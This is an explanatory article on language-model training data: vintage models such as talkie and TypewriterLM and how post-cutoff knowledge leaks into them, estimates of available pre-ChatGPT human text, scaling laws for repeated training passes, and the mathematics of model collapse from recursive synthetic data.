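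He and colleagues used the models to estimate how much look-ahead bias inflates trading results. For each year from 2007 to 2023, the previous year's model classified news headlines as good or bad for a company's stock, and a simulated investor bought the first group and bet against the second. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk, was 0.95. It was 1.53 with Qwen 1.5 and 1.76 with Llama 3.2, both ordinary models. The researchers conclude that at least 54% of the apparent success (0.95 / 1.76) does not depend on leakage. The rest may come from leakage or from the ordinary models' better reading of the headlines, since Qwen trained on about 31 times as much text.

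*DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, using 12 models that differ only in their cutoffs, which range from 2013 to 2024. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The Sharpe ratio was 3.20 when the previous year's model classified each year's headlines, and 3.65 when the 2024 model classified them all. The models without later knowledge therefore achieved about 88% of the 2024 model's ratio, which is consistent with He and colleagues' lower bound of 54%. The remaining 12% may not all be leakage, because the 2024 model also did slightly better than the earliest models on general language tests.

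DatedGPT's cutoffs are based on the date Common Crawl saved each page, which is the latest date the page's text could have been written. A page saved in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it can't contain news from 2016.

Kakhbod and Li (2025), in *NoLBERT*, also exclude text that is too old, to avoid "lookback bias", in which a model confuses a word's current meaning with an earlier one. In the early 1900s, for instance, "running a program" meant organizing an event. They trained their model only on text from 1976 to 1995. It is small, with 109 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and turns text into data for statistical analysis instead of writing answers.

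To check the cutoff, Kakhbod and Li chose 20 words that have gained a new meaning since 1995, such as "token", which now also means a unit of cryptocurrency. GPT-5 wrote a sentence for each meaning, and the researchers hid the word. NoLBERT typically gave the hidden word about 16 times as much probability in the sentence with the older meaning. In a similar test with 19th-century meanings, it favoured the 1976–1995 sense by a factor of about 13. The model clearly reflects its period, but a small amount of later text would hardly have changed these results. Kakhbod and Li also list blogs among their sources. Hardly anyone had a blog by 1995, so some of the texts may be newer than their dates.

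### talkie, a model from 1930

Most yearly-cutoff models stop within the past few decades, but vintage models go back much further. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States.

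They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, with the same design and amount of computation. The two did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did much worse on tests of knowledge. Removing the many questions about things nobody knew in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The researchers suspect the other half comes from badly transcribed text and the different mix of subjects in old books.

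Researchers tested whether talkie could learn to program in Python, which first appeared in 1991. They showed it a few randomly chosen Python functions and then gave it problems from a standard programming test, with 100 attempts at each. It solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, and all its correct programs were either one simple line or a small change to an example. Its best solution was a function for decoding messages. The prompt contained the encoding function, which moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie changed a plus sign to a minus.

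Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. It may, but a model that copied the encoding function with small random changes would also have a fair chance of producing the minus sign at least once in 100 attempts. A better test would compare how often talkie makes the right change with how often it makes equally small wrong ones.

The article on talkie reports that the model has learned about events after 1930, although it also describes vintage models as "contamination-free by construction". Asked who was president in 1936, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters named Franklin D. Roosevelt and three of his laws, two of them with the wrong year. A well-read person in 1930 might have guessed Roosevelt, then governor of New York, but not the titles of laws from 1933. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World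 War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

The phrase is therefore true of the design but not of the finished model. It still reasonably describes the Python experiment, because a few leaked documents about the 1940s would not help a model write Python, and talkie's weak results give no sign that it had been trained on code. It is misleading for forecasting experiments. One of these measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie. The descriptions became more surprising after 1930, but the rise was sharpest for events of the 1950s and 1960s. Events of the 1930s and 1940s may have been less surprising because they resembled what came before, or because talkie's training data included text about them.

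### TypewriterLM, a model from 1913

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues took more precautions with TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). The model has 7.24 billion parameters, and its corpus of 54 billion tokens covers 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the corpus comes from books in Harvard's libraries. The rest includes parliamentary debates, scientific papers and records of London criminal trials.

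Their cleaning rules delete ownership stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' names, web addresses, publishers' details and credits for modern editors. They also built the model's token vocabulary from the historical corpus, so that no tokens would be chosen to suit modern text.

For the chat version, the team restricted the example answers to words that appear in a historical source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Numbers also had to come from the passage. A program rejected answers that broke these rules, but allowed for transcription errors in spelling. This made it hard for an answer to add a modern fact, but modern models still influenced the training. Claude wrote the first 1,000 questions, and a modern model helped choose which question-and-answer pairs to keep.

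To test the cutoff, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries. They first measured how surprising each model found the description of an event:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes

Each extra bit means the model assigns the text half the probability. Dividing by the text's length in bytes (one per ordinary English letter) makes long and short descriptions comparable. It also allows comparisons between models that split text into tokens differently, which perplexity per token does not.

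TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte on descriptions of events before its cutoff and 1.60 on later ones. At those rates, the model assigns a 100-letter description of a later event a probability about 70 billion times lower. For talkie, the average rose from 1.14 to 1.61. Llama 3.1, a modern model, scored about the same on events from all periods, so the later descriptions are not inherently harder to predict.

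But an average over hundreds of events can't reveal a few leaks, so the team also asked the models about each event directly. They dropped descriptions that contained a year and kept the 1,744 events that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could explain and date correctly. Gemini then graded the answers. Under the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and some correct information that was not in the question. The relaxed standard did not require the year. The table shows the results for the chat versions.

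| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

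How much a model's results on later events can prove depends on its results on earlier ones. TimeCapsuleLLM answered no questions about later events correctly, but it also answered almost none about earlier events, so its failure on the later ones is uninformative. Under the strict standard, TypewriterLM answered one of the 1,168 later questions correctly, when it should have answered about 72 if its training data had covered later events as well as earlier ones. Under the relaxed standard, talkie answered about nine of 1,025 later questions correctly, compared with an expected 546 or so. Both models' training data clearly contained far less about the years after their cutoffs than about the years before.

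The test still misses leaks. Under the strict standard, talkie scored zero on later events, although its makers had found that it contained information about the 1930s and 1940s. In a previous run of the same test, it had correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933. A model's answers can change between runs, and a list of famous events covers only a small part of the information it might contain.

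### How later knowledge gets in

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to their probable sources. The model knew that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, a fact that appears in a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version knew about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which appears in the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, a series that began in 1789. The main date in the library's catalogue is the year of printing for a book, but for a series it can be the year of the first volume. The team's filter used this date for every volume, so volumes printed after the cutoff year could pass.

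This kind of error is probably the most damaging, because it lets in whole volumes of later text. It is also easy to miss, since a volume of 200,000 tokens would be only about one part in 270,000 of TypewriterLM's corpus. The remedy is either to find each volume's printing date or to leave out series altogether, which would also exclude many genuinely old journals.

Later text can also enter through modern introductions and footnotes. A publisher may reprint a novel from 1850 with an essay from 1990, and a catalogue may list the reprint under 1850. Levine and colleagues removed anachronistic documents with a program that looks for telltale phrases. Because the program classified whole documents, it could easily have missed a few modern footnotes in a long old book. Later edits to live web pages cause the same problem.

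Libraries and scanning projects also add modern text to old texts. Luo and colleagues mention that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Such phrases contain little information about later history, so they matter less than a misdated volume, but they show that the filter let modern text through.

The newest text-recognition programs are language models that can read images, and Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts into a transcription. They use their knowledge of language to fill in unclear words, so they make fewer errors than older programs, which tend to produce garbled letters. The transcription of a page from 1900 can therefore contain something that nobody knew then, even if the catalogue dates the page correctly.

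The last route is the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Levine and colleagues began with etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other old reference works. But they then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate talkie's answers, trained it towards the answers with higher ratings, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this made talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After the training, the smaller version wrote in "listicles", the numbered lists common on modern websites. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, therefore considers the chat version less pure than the base model, which has not had this training. The base model is better suited to research on period attitudes or style, even though it can only continue a text and is harder to question.

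Sarkar and Vafa point out that the choice of documents can reflect later events even if every document is old. For example, a model trained only on pre-2000 news about companies that still existed in 2020 would learn from data in which companies rarely fail. Historical collections may have a milder form of this bias, since later librarians chose which books to keep and scan.

How much misdated text matters depends on the experiment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. One misdated physics textbook could ruin that test, while a study of how Victorians used the word "train" could still work with hundreds of misdated books. For a test like Hassabis's, researchers need to search the training data for the answer and for words that came into use with it. Luo and colleagues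 have released their data, which makes such a search possible. Willison reports that talkie's makers had not released theirs as of April 2026, but had promised to share it or at least the programs needed to rebuild it.

### The cost of using only old text

Vintage models are weaker than modern ones of the same size, partly because nobody published digitally in 1930, so every page has to be transcribed. Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. A model trained on the output of conventional text-recognition software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on transcriptions by people. Cleaning up obvious errors with simple rules raised this to about 70%.

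Builders face an awkward choice because the more accurate modern programs are also the ones that insert modern facts. Levine and colleagues are developing their own text-recognition system for historical documents. Luo and colleagues instead keep only the Harvard books with high transcription scores, which gives them cleaner text but less of it.

Vintage models seem weaker than they are partly because they are tested in modern English. HellaSwag, a common test of everyday reasoning, asks a model to choose the most sensible continuation of a short passage. When Luo and colleagues removed passages about modern topics, most models' scores barely changed. They then had Claude rewrite 2,048 of the remaining passages in older prose, so that "baking cookies" might become baking biscuits at the hearth. The accuracy of TypewriterLM, a vintage model, rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a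 modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. This narrowed the gap between them from 30 points to 14.

### Other vintage models

Ranke-4B, which a team of economic historians introduced in 2025, comes in several versions with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. According to Luo and colleagues, it was trained on 80 billion tokens. Researchers can compare versions with cutoffs before and after an event. If only the later versions can answer questions about the event, this is much better evidence that the cutoff works than one model's failure to answer, which may just mean that the model is bad at recalling facts.

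Newer projects have extended the idea to other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese built to study knowledge cutoffs. The makers of talkie hoped to release a model comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but there is no sign of a successor yet. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

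For facts about 1850, a good modern model is usually a better source than a vintage one. *Chronologic* (2026) tested how well models represent earlier periods. The best recent models scored over 90% on questions of historical knowledge and on filling gaps in old texts, and talkie did worse. However, talkie was better than GPT-4o at writing passages that might have appeared in a given historical setting, though only modestly good at matching the style of a particular decade. It tended to make 19th-century prose sound too modern, probably because more of its training text comes from the later decades. A vintage model is worth using, despite its lower ability, when knowledge of later events would spoil the experiment.

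## Is there enough human text from before AI to train on?

Vintage models are small partly because so little old print has been digitized. A developer who accepts anything written before ChatGPT has far more text to choose from, but nobody can write any more of it, and it contains nothing about recent events. A few companies also hold large private collections of it that others can't use.

### Counting the web

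The best-known estimate of the supply comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, began with the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. The average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. So

tokens on the indexed web = pages × bytes per page / bytes per token

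which comes to about 440 trillion. When Villalobos and colleagues let all three inputs vary within their likely ranges, the median was 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. The page count causes most of the uncertainty, since it could be as low as 100 billion or as high as 1,200 billion.

The team then adjusted for quality and repetition. Much of the web is junk, and filtering experiments suggested that developers can train on only 10% to 40% of the text left after removing duplicates without making their models much worse. But developers can also train on the same text several times, so the team multiplied the usable text by up to five. For example, keeping 20% of 510 trillion tokens and counting each three times gives 306 trillion. The published estimate is about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

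Epoch's figure of 300 trillion tokens includes repeats. In the example above, only about 100 trillion of the tokens are distinct. People sometimes misread the figure as a count of distinct text, as when willdepue's *A Stargate for Data* gives 300 trillion as the amount of "useful public human text".

The estimate also covers the whole web of 2024, and much of the web from before ChatGPT is no longer online. Estimates of the share of links that stop working each year range from 2% to 16%. At those rates, 8% to 50% of the links that worked in late 2022 no longer work, so anyone who wants the web from that time needs an archive. Common Crawl held about 130 trillion tokens in 2024, most of them probably from before ChatGPT. Keeping 20% of the 130 trillion leaves 26 trillion.

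FineWeb, a public dataset, suggests this is about right. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how FineWeb's makers filtered 96 Common Crawl snapshots down to 15 trillion tokens of English. They removed duplicates within each snapshot but not between snapshots, so the amount of unique text is smaller. Text in other languages would add to the total. For comparison, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024.

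### When will it run out?

Villalobos and colleagues found that the datasets used for notable language models had grown about 2.4-fold a year, and that the largest held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. At that rate, the largest would reach 300 trillion tokens in just under four years. Their full forecast, which also allowed for limits on computing power, gave 2028 as the median year in which a single training run would use the whole stock, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

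The forecast date for running out of human text depends on how developers divide computing power between model size and the amount of training text. A small model trained on a lot of text costs less to run than a large one trained on less, so developers often "overtrain", meaning they use more text than would give the best model for the same amount of training computation. The forecast year was 2027 if they overtrained by a factor of five, and 2025 if they overtrained by a factor of 100. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version was overtrained by a factor of ten.

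An earlier version of the forecast, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It assumed that about half of such text had to come from books, scientific papers and similar sources. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than those sources, which raised the estimate of available text fivefold. They also showed that repeating text did little harm, which raised the estimate another two to five times. Together, these two findings delayed the predicted date by four years, and new findings could easily change it again.

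It is now late 2026, so the forecast interval has begun. The leading developers don't publish the size of their datasets, so outsiders can't tell how much of the stock they have used. Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* estimates that training datasets grow 2.7-fold a year. If the largest ones had grown at that rate since Llama 3, they would now hold about 200 trillion tokens. Some of that would be images, video or synthetic data, so the amount of human text is probably lower.

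Epoch AI still thought in 2025 that training runs could use up public human text before 2030. As in 2024, it expected developers to find ways around the shortage. One reason was that images, video and audio might expand the supply of data tenfold or more, although the 2024 paper had judged the stocks of images and video too small to prevent a shortage. The newer estimate is uncertain because nobody knows how much training on video improves a model's writing or reasoning.

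The other reason was synthetic data. Developers now improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek R1 needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems for this stage, from which it generated trillions of tokens. According to *pretraining progress is mostly data*, an analysis on Dwarkesh Patel's website, many of the gains of the last two years have come from reinforcement learning. The older forecast of 2026 to 2032 still circulates, for example in the AI Index report that Data Stewards' *AI summer, data winter* discusses, but it covers only one kind of data and does not predict an end to progress.

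### How many times can a model train on the same text?

Even if the stock of text can't grow, a developer can train on it more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), the standard reference, measured how quickly text becomes less useful as it is repeated. According to the summary in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), up to about four passes are nearly as good as new text, gains remain worthwhile until about 16, and they stop at about 40.

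Their formula, as Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, restate it, is

effective tokens = U × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a constant that sets how fast the value fades. The table uses 15 for R\*, which is close to the value that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted.

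| Passes | Worth this many passes over new text | Value of the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 38% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 8% |

However often the developer repeats the corpus, it can never be worth more than 16 times its size.

By this formula, four passes over the 26 trillion usable tokens in Common Crawl are equivalent to about 97 trillion new tokens. That is more than six times the amount used to train Llama 3, so there is plenty of text from before ChatGPT to train a model of that class. The largest training runs may now use about twice as much, and matching 200 trillion new tokens would take about ten passes.

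The formula overestimates the benefit of many passes, because it implies that an extra pass can be useless but never harmful. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that a model's errors began to rise when the researchers repeated a set of texts too many times. The model had started to overfit, meaning it learned those texts so closely that it predicted new ones less well.

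Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty for this. In its simplest form,

loss = loss if every pass were new text + P × R × N / U

where loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text, N is the number of parameters and P is a constant. A model with twice as many parameters pays twice the penalty, as does one trained on half as much distinct text. In one test, the researchers had 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of computation. The older formula recommended seven passes with a 950-million-parameter model, which reached a perplexity of 19.34. Their own recommended three passes with a 2.2-billion-parameter model, which reached 17.73, a clear improvement.

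A corpus the size of the web may allow more than three passes. The larger model in that test had more than four parameters for every distinct token. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 26 trillion tokens, would have about 0.04, so the penalty should be far smaller if the formula still holds at that scale. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, though for a much simpler model. The warning matters most for small collections, such as historical archives or text in a language with few websites.

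Changes to the training method can also make repetition less harmful. Lovelace and colleagues reduced their penalty by about 70% with much stronger weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small and so discourages memorization. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined repeated passes, stronger weight decay, larger models and an ensemble, in which several separately trained models make a joint prediction. It estimated that with enough computation, 200 million tokens could then match the results of about a billion. Training an ensemble takes a lot of computation, so *q0* (2026) aimed for a similar benefit by using copies of one model saved at different points in a single training run. All these experiments used collections at least a few thousand times smaller than the usable part of Common Crawl. They suggest that developers could get more from old text than the four-pass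 rule implies, but the gains may shrink at full scale.

### Does older text train better models?

If AI writing damaged training data badly, models trained on recent web pages should do worse than models trained on older ones. *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's article about its dataset of the same name, reports the most direct comparison. For each of the 96 Common Crawl snapshots, the team trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters, each on a different random sample of 27 billion tokens. The team applied the same basic filtering to every snapshot and averaged each pair's scores on a group of standard tests.

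Some snapshots produced much better models than others. The team also counted phrases that ChatGPT often uses, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "it's important to note". The frequency of these phrases was roughly constant until the spring 2023 snapshot and rose steeply after that. The last few snapshots, from 2023 and 2024, therefore had more signs of AI text, but they still did as well as most older ones, or better.

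Hugging Face is careful not to conclude that AI text helped. The team looked at changes in the most common websites and at whether some snapshots contained the test questions, but could not explain the differences. Two models per snapshot is also a small sample.

The comparison also can't show what happens when AI text is common. If AI writing spread at the rate that Visokay and colleagues estimate, only about 6% of web pages contained any by spring 2024, compared with about 24% in August 2026. The team that ran the comparison also doubts whether the result would hold for much larger training runs. The result is good evidence against the strong claim that web text became useless for training after 2022, but it is little help in judging today's web.

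*pretraining progress is mostly data* combined seven public training methods with seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and tested the resulting models on fairly easy English questions. Using the 2025 dataset instead of the 2019 one reduced the computation needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 12, while newer training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

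The improvement between the 2019 and 2025 datasets came mainly from better selection, and it does not show that text from 2025 is better than text from 2019. Most of the datasets were selected from the same Common Crawl. The 2019 dataset consisted of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the 2025 dataset, a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model could select from all of Common Crawl. Newer datasets were not always better either, since the Pile, with its patents, court opinions and computer code, did worse on these tests than the older Reddit selection.

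Someone who wants only text from before ChatGPT can apply 2026 filters to 2021 snapshots, and the gain from better filtering is probably much larger than any loss from leaving out recent pages. FineWeb-Edu, a stricter selection from FineWeb, shows how large such gains can be. Llama 3 graded several hundred thousand pages for educational value, and a small program was trained to imitate the grades. Keeping only the pages that scored well raised a model's accuracy from 46% to 57% on a test of school science and from 33% to 37% on a broad knowledge test.

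But the stricter filter removed 92% of the text, leaving 1.3 trillion tokens. It also shifted the mix of subjects toward history and education and away from business, entertainment and travel. Strict filtering shrinks a fixed stock of text, so a developer who wants a long training run has to make more passes over what remains. *pretraining progress is mostly data* suggests that large models may do better with a bigger, less selective dataset, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text without losing much.

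None of these experiments measured how out of date the models were. A model trained on a 2019 snapshot can do well on a school science test without any information about the pandemic. Web search partly solves this problem. Epoch AI points out that if models get better at using search tools, developers will have less need to collect facts that a model can look up. Search probably helps less when writing a sensible query requires background knowledge, as with a new programming language. A developer could also train mostly on old text and add a much smaller, carefully checked set of recent documents.

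### New supplies of old text

People can still add to the supply of pre-2022 training text by digitizing more of it. Harvard's library has released the text of nearly a million books, about 242 billion tokens, in a collection called Institutional Books. That is nearly as much as talkie was trained on. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Another year's books come out of copyright in the United States each January.

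A trillion tokens from old books would greatly help research on vintage models, but would do little for the largest modern models because it is about 4% of the usable text in Common Crawl and scanning errors reduce its value. Old books may still be worth more than this share suggests, since they cover periods and subjects that the web covers badly.

Hiring people to write training text is even less practical. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words a year. Their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. Paid writing makes sense for small, specialized sets of examples, such as expert answers, but not for the bulk of a training corpus.

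Private text is the largest source that developers have hardly used. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and similar platforms hold about a quadrillion tokens, and that messaging apps hold about as many. They doubt that developers could use much of this text, because the people who wrote it never expected anyone to train AI on it, its average quality is probably lower than the web's, and rival companies own different parts of it. Even using all of it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand for data has been growing so fast.

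### Who holds the old text?

Some lawyers and AI researchers worry that a few companies will control the remaining clean data. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, an article on the website of a Harvard law journal, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues argue that firms which collected data before 2022 have an advantage that newcomers may never be able to buy. Anyone who starts collecting now will also collect AI text, which they can't reliably remove. If training on such text causes model collapse, the newcomers' models will be worse. Companies that ran email, messaging, spell-checking or photo-storage services before 2022 have an especially strong advantage because their archives never appeared on the public web.

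Burden and colleagues add that established AI companies have millions of users who rate answers or choose between two versions. Newcomers lack these users because their models are worse, and without the users' feedback their models stay worse.

European competition law offers some ways to open up such data. Regulators can strike down contracts that stop a data owner from supplying anyone else, or approve a merger on condition that the merged company shares its datasets. In most other cases, a newcomer would have to prove that the owner dominates its market and is blocking access without a good reason. Burden and colleagues consider this very hard. Such cases take years, the owner can object on grounds of copyright, trade secrets or privacy, and few start-ups want to spend money suing a large technology company. In 2021, Germany introduced a rule specifically for data access, but it has yet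 to prove effective.

They therefore propose requiring holders of large, clean datasets to give access to anyone with a demonstrable need, for a fee based on reasonable costs. They also propose a "data trustee", perhaps an international organisation, to store the remaining pre-2022 data and collect as much as possible now, before more AI text accumulates. The trustee could charge royalties for commercial training, share them with the main contributors, and give non-commercial researchers cheaper or free access. For sensitive data, it could use federated learning, in which the model trains where the data is stored, so nobody has to hand over a copy.

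The argument is weakest for public text. Anyone can download Common Crawl's old snapshots, and FineWeb is free, so a newcomer can start with trillions of tokens from before ChatGPT. FineWeb's comparison also gives no sign that moderate amounts of AI text put latecomers at a serious disadvantage. Any lasting advantage must come mainly from private archives, where the privacy objection applies. Forcing an email provider to share its users' emails would increase the harm to their privacy by giving more companies access. Federated learning would reduce the privacy risk but not remove it, because a model can memorize and repeat parts of its training data.

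Synthetic data weakens the argument further. In mathematics and programming, a company can generate its own problems and check the answers automatically, without any old text. But this may also favour large companies, because it takes a lot of computing power. Having many users seems a more durable advantage than having old data, and a trustee for pre-2022 text would not affect it.

Burden and colleagues acknowledge that hackers could steal centrally stored data or deliberately contaminate it, and that the trustee would have to stay secure, well funded and politically independent for decades. A trustee limited to text that was already public would avoid most of the privacy risk, although much of that text is still under copyright. It would also be a fairly cheap safeguard in case AI text turns out to do more damage than the evidence so far suggests. But Burden and colleagues point out that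 date stamps are easy to change, so the trustee could not accept a file just because it was labelled "2021". Old web snapshots that several institutions copied at the time would be the safest place to start.

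## Does training on AI-written text ruin a model?

Training on AI-written text ruins a model if each generation learns only from the output of the one before it. Developers have no reason to train models that way. They can keep their old data and add to it, and experiments that do this have found anything from moderate harm to a small benefit. Much of the disagreement about model collapse comes from researchers using the term for different kinds of damage.

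### Copies of copies

Suppose a simple model fits a normal curve to the measured heights of n people by estimating their mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). A second model fits a curve to n heights drawn from the first model's curve instead of from real people. A third model is fitted to heights drawn from the second's curve in the same way, and so on.

Each fit loses a little of the spread. The mean of a sample lies in the middle of that sample, so the sampled heights are slightly closer to it than to the true mean. If the model divides the sum of squared distances by n, its expected variance is (n − 1)/n of the variance of the curve that produced the sample. Over many rounds this gives

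expected variance after t rounds = original variance × ((n − 1)/n)^t

With n = 100, each round removes 1% of the remaining variance, so about 37% is left after 100 rounds. Rare cases disappear fastest. In the original curve, about one person in 44 is more than two standard deviations above the mean. In the shrunken curve, if the mean hasn't moved, only one in 2,100 is above that same height. Larger samples slow the loss. With n = 10,000, 100 rounds remove only 1% of the variance.

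Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead, which makes the expected variance correct. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance still eventually shrinks to zero. Each round multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1. If that factor were equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, one round of each would leave 75% of the original variance. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up while most runs shrink. After 100 rounds with n = 100, the median run keeps about 36% of its variance with the correction and about 13% without it.

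Words can disappear in the same way. If a model writes 1,000 words, a word that it uses once in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing. If the next model copies the word frequencies in that text, it will never use the missing word again. Shumailov and colleagues show that a chain of such models always ends with a single word repeated forever, and that a word with a 1% share at the start has a 99% chance of vanishing. Real language models give every word at least a tiny probability, so they could recover a lost word, but nothing in their training data would make that word more likely.

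Early model collapse is the loss of rare cases. In late model collapse, the output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied. Small samples are the main cause. A model may also be too simple for its data, as when someone fits one normal curve to data with two peaks, and the training procedure can add errors.

In theory, training each generation on a bigger sample can stop the decline without any new human data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that information is lost if every generation trains on the same amount of data, but that increasing the amount fast enough prevents collapse. In the height example, starting with a sample of 100 and doubling it every round limits the total loss to about 2%, however many rounds follow. Doubling soon becomes expensive, and the sample must grow even faster if the models' errors are biased, meaning that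 they tend to go in one direction.

### The experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues also tried the loop on OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, split into blocks of 64 tokens. The fine-tuned model then generated the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and continued the process for nine generations. They ran the whole experiment five times.

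Before any fine-tuning, the model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text was 115 (lower is better). Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced it to 34. Later generations, trained on synthetic text with none of the original articles, scored 20 to 28 points worse than 34. They still did far better than the model without fine-tuning, so they had learned something useful from the synthetic text.

In a second version, every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly. The original data may not fully explain the smaller decline, because these models made ten passes over their training data and the others made five.

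Some of the output became stranger than the average perplexity indicates. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled but relevant sentences about architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team discouraged the models from repeating themselves, perplexity doubled compared with the original.

The models generated text with beam search, keeping the five most probable continuations at each step and discarding the rest. This probably sped up the decline, because unusual wording had little chance of reaching the next generation. Chatbots usually choose words with more randomness. The main version of the experiment differed even more from real training by discarding all the human text after the first generation.

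### What changes if developers keep the old data?

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared throwing old data away with keeping it. In their simplest mathematical example, a model estimates one number, such as average height, from a batch of data, with an expected squared error of v. If each new model learns only from a batch that the previous model produced, its estimate includes the previous error plus a new, independent one of the same expected size. The expected squared errors add up, so after n rounds the total is n × v.

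Now suppose that everyone keeps all the earlier batches. In round i, the new batch is one of i equal batches, and the others already average out to the previous estimate. The new batch can therefore move the estimate by only a fraction of its own random error:

new estimate = old estimate + (new batch's error) / i

Squaring the fraction means that round i adds v/i² to the expected squared error. The total after n rounds is

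v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same result for linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of variables. In that case, v equals σ²d / (T − d − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of variables and T is the number of data points added each round.

They also consider an intermediate case, in which each model learns only from its predecessor's output, but the amount of output grows by one batch per round. This separates the effect of keeping the original data from the effect of having more data. Round i adds v/i to the expected squared error, so the error grows slowly but without limit. The table gives this error as a multiple of v.

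| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace it with a growing amount | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.64 |

After 100 rounds of keeping everything, only 1% of the data is real. Even if models publish far more than one equal batch per round, the factor in the one-number example stays below 2 however large the later batches are, because larger batches contain less random error.

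The more important assumption is that the errors are random. Suppose each model's output is also too high by a fixed amount b. If everyone keeps the old data, the total bias grows by b/2, then b/3, then b/4, and reaches about 4.2b after 100 rounds. That is much less than the 99b that would result from replacing the old data each round, but the bias still grows without limit.

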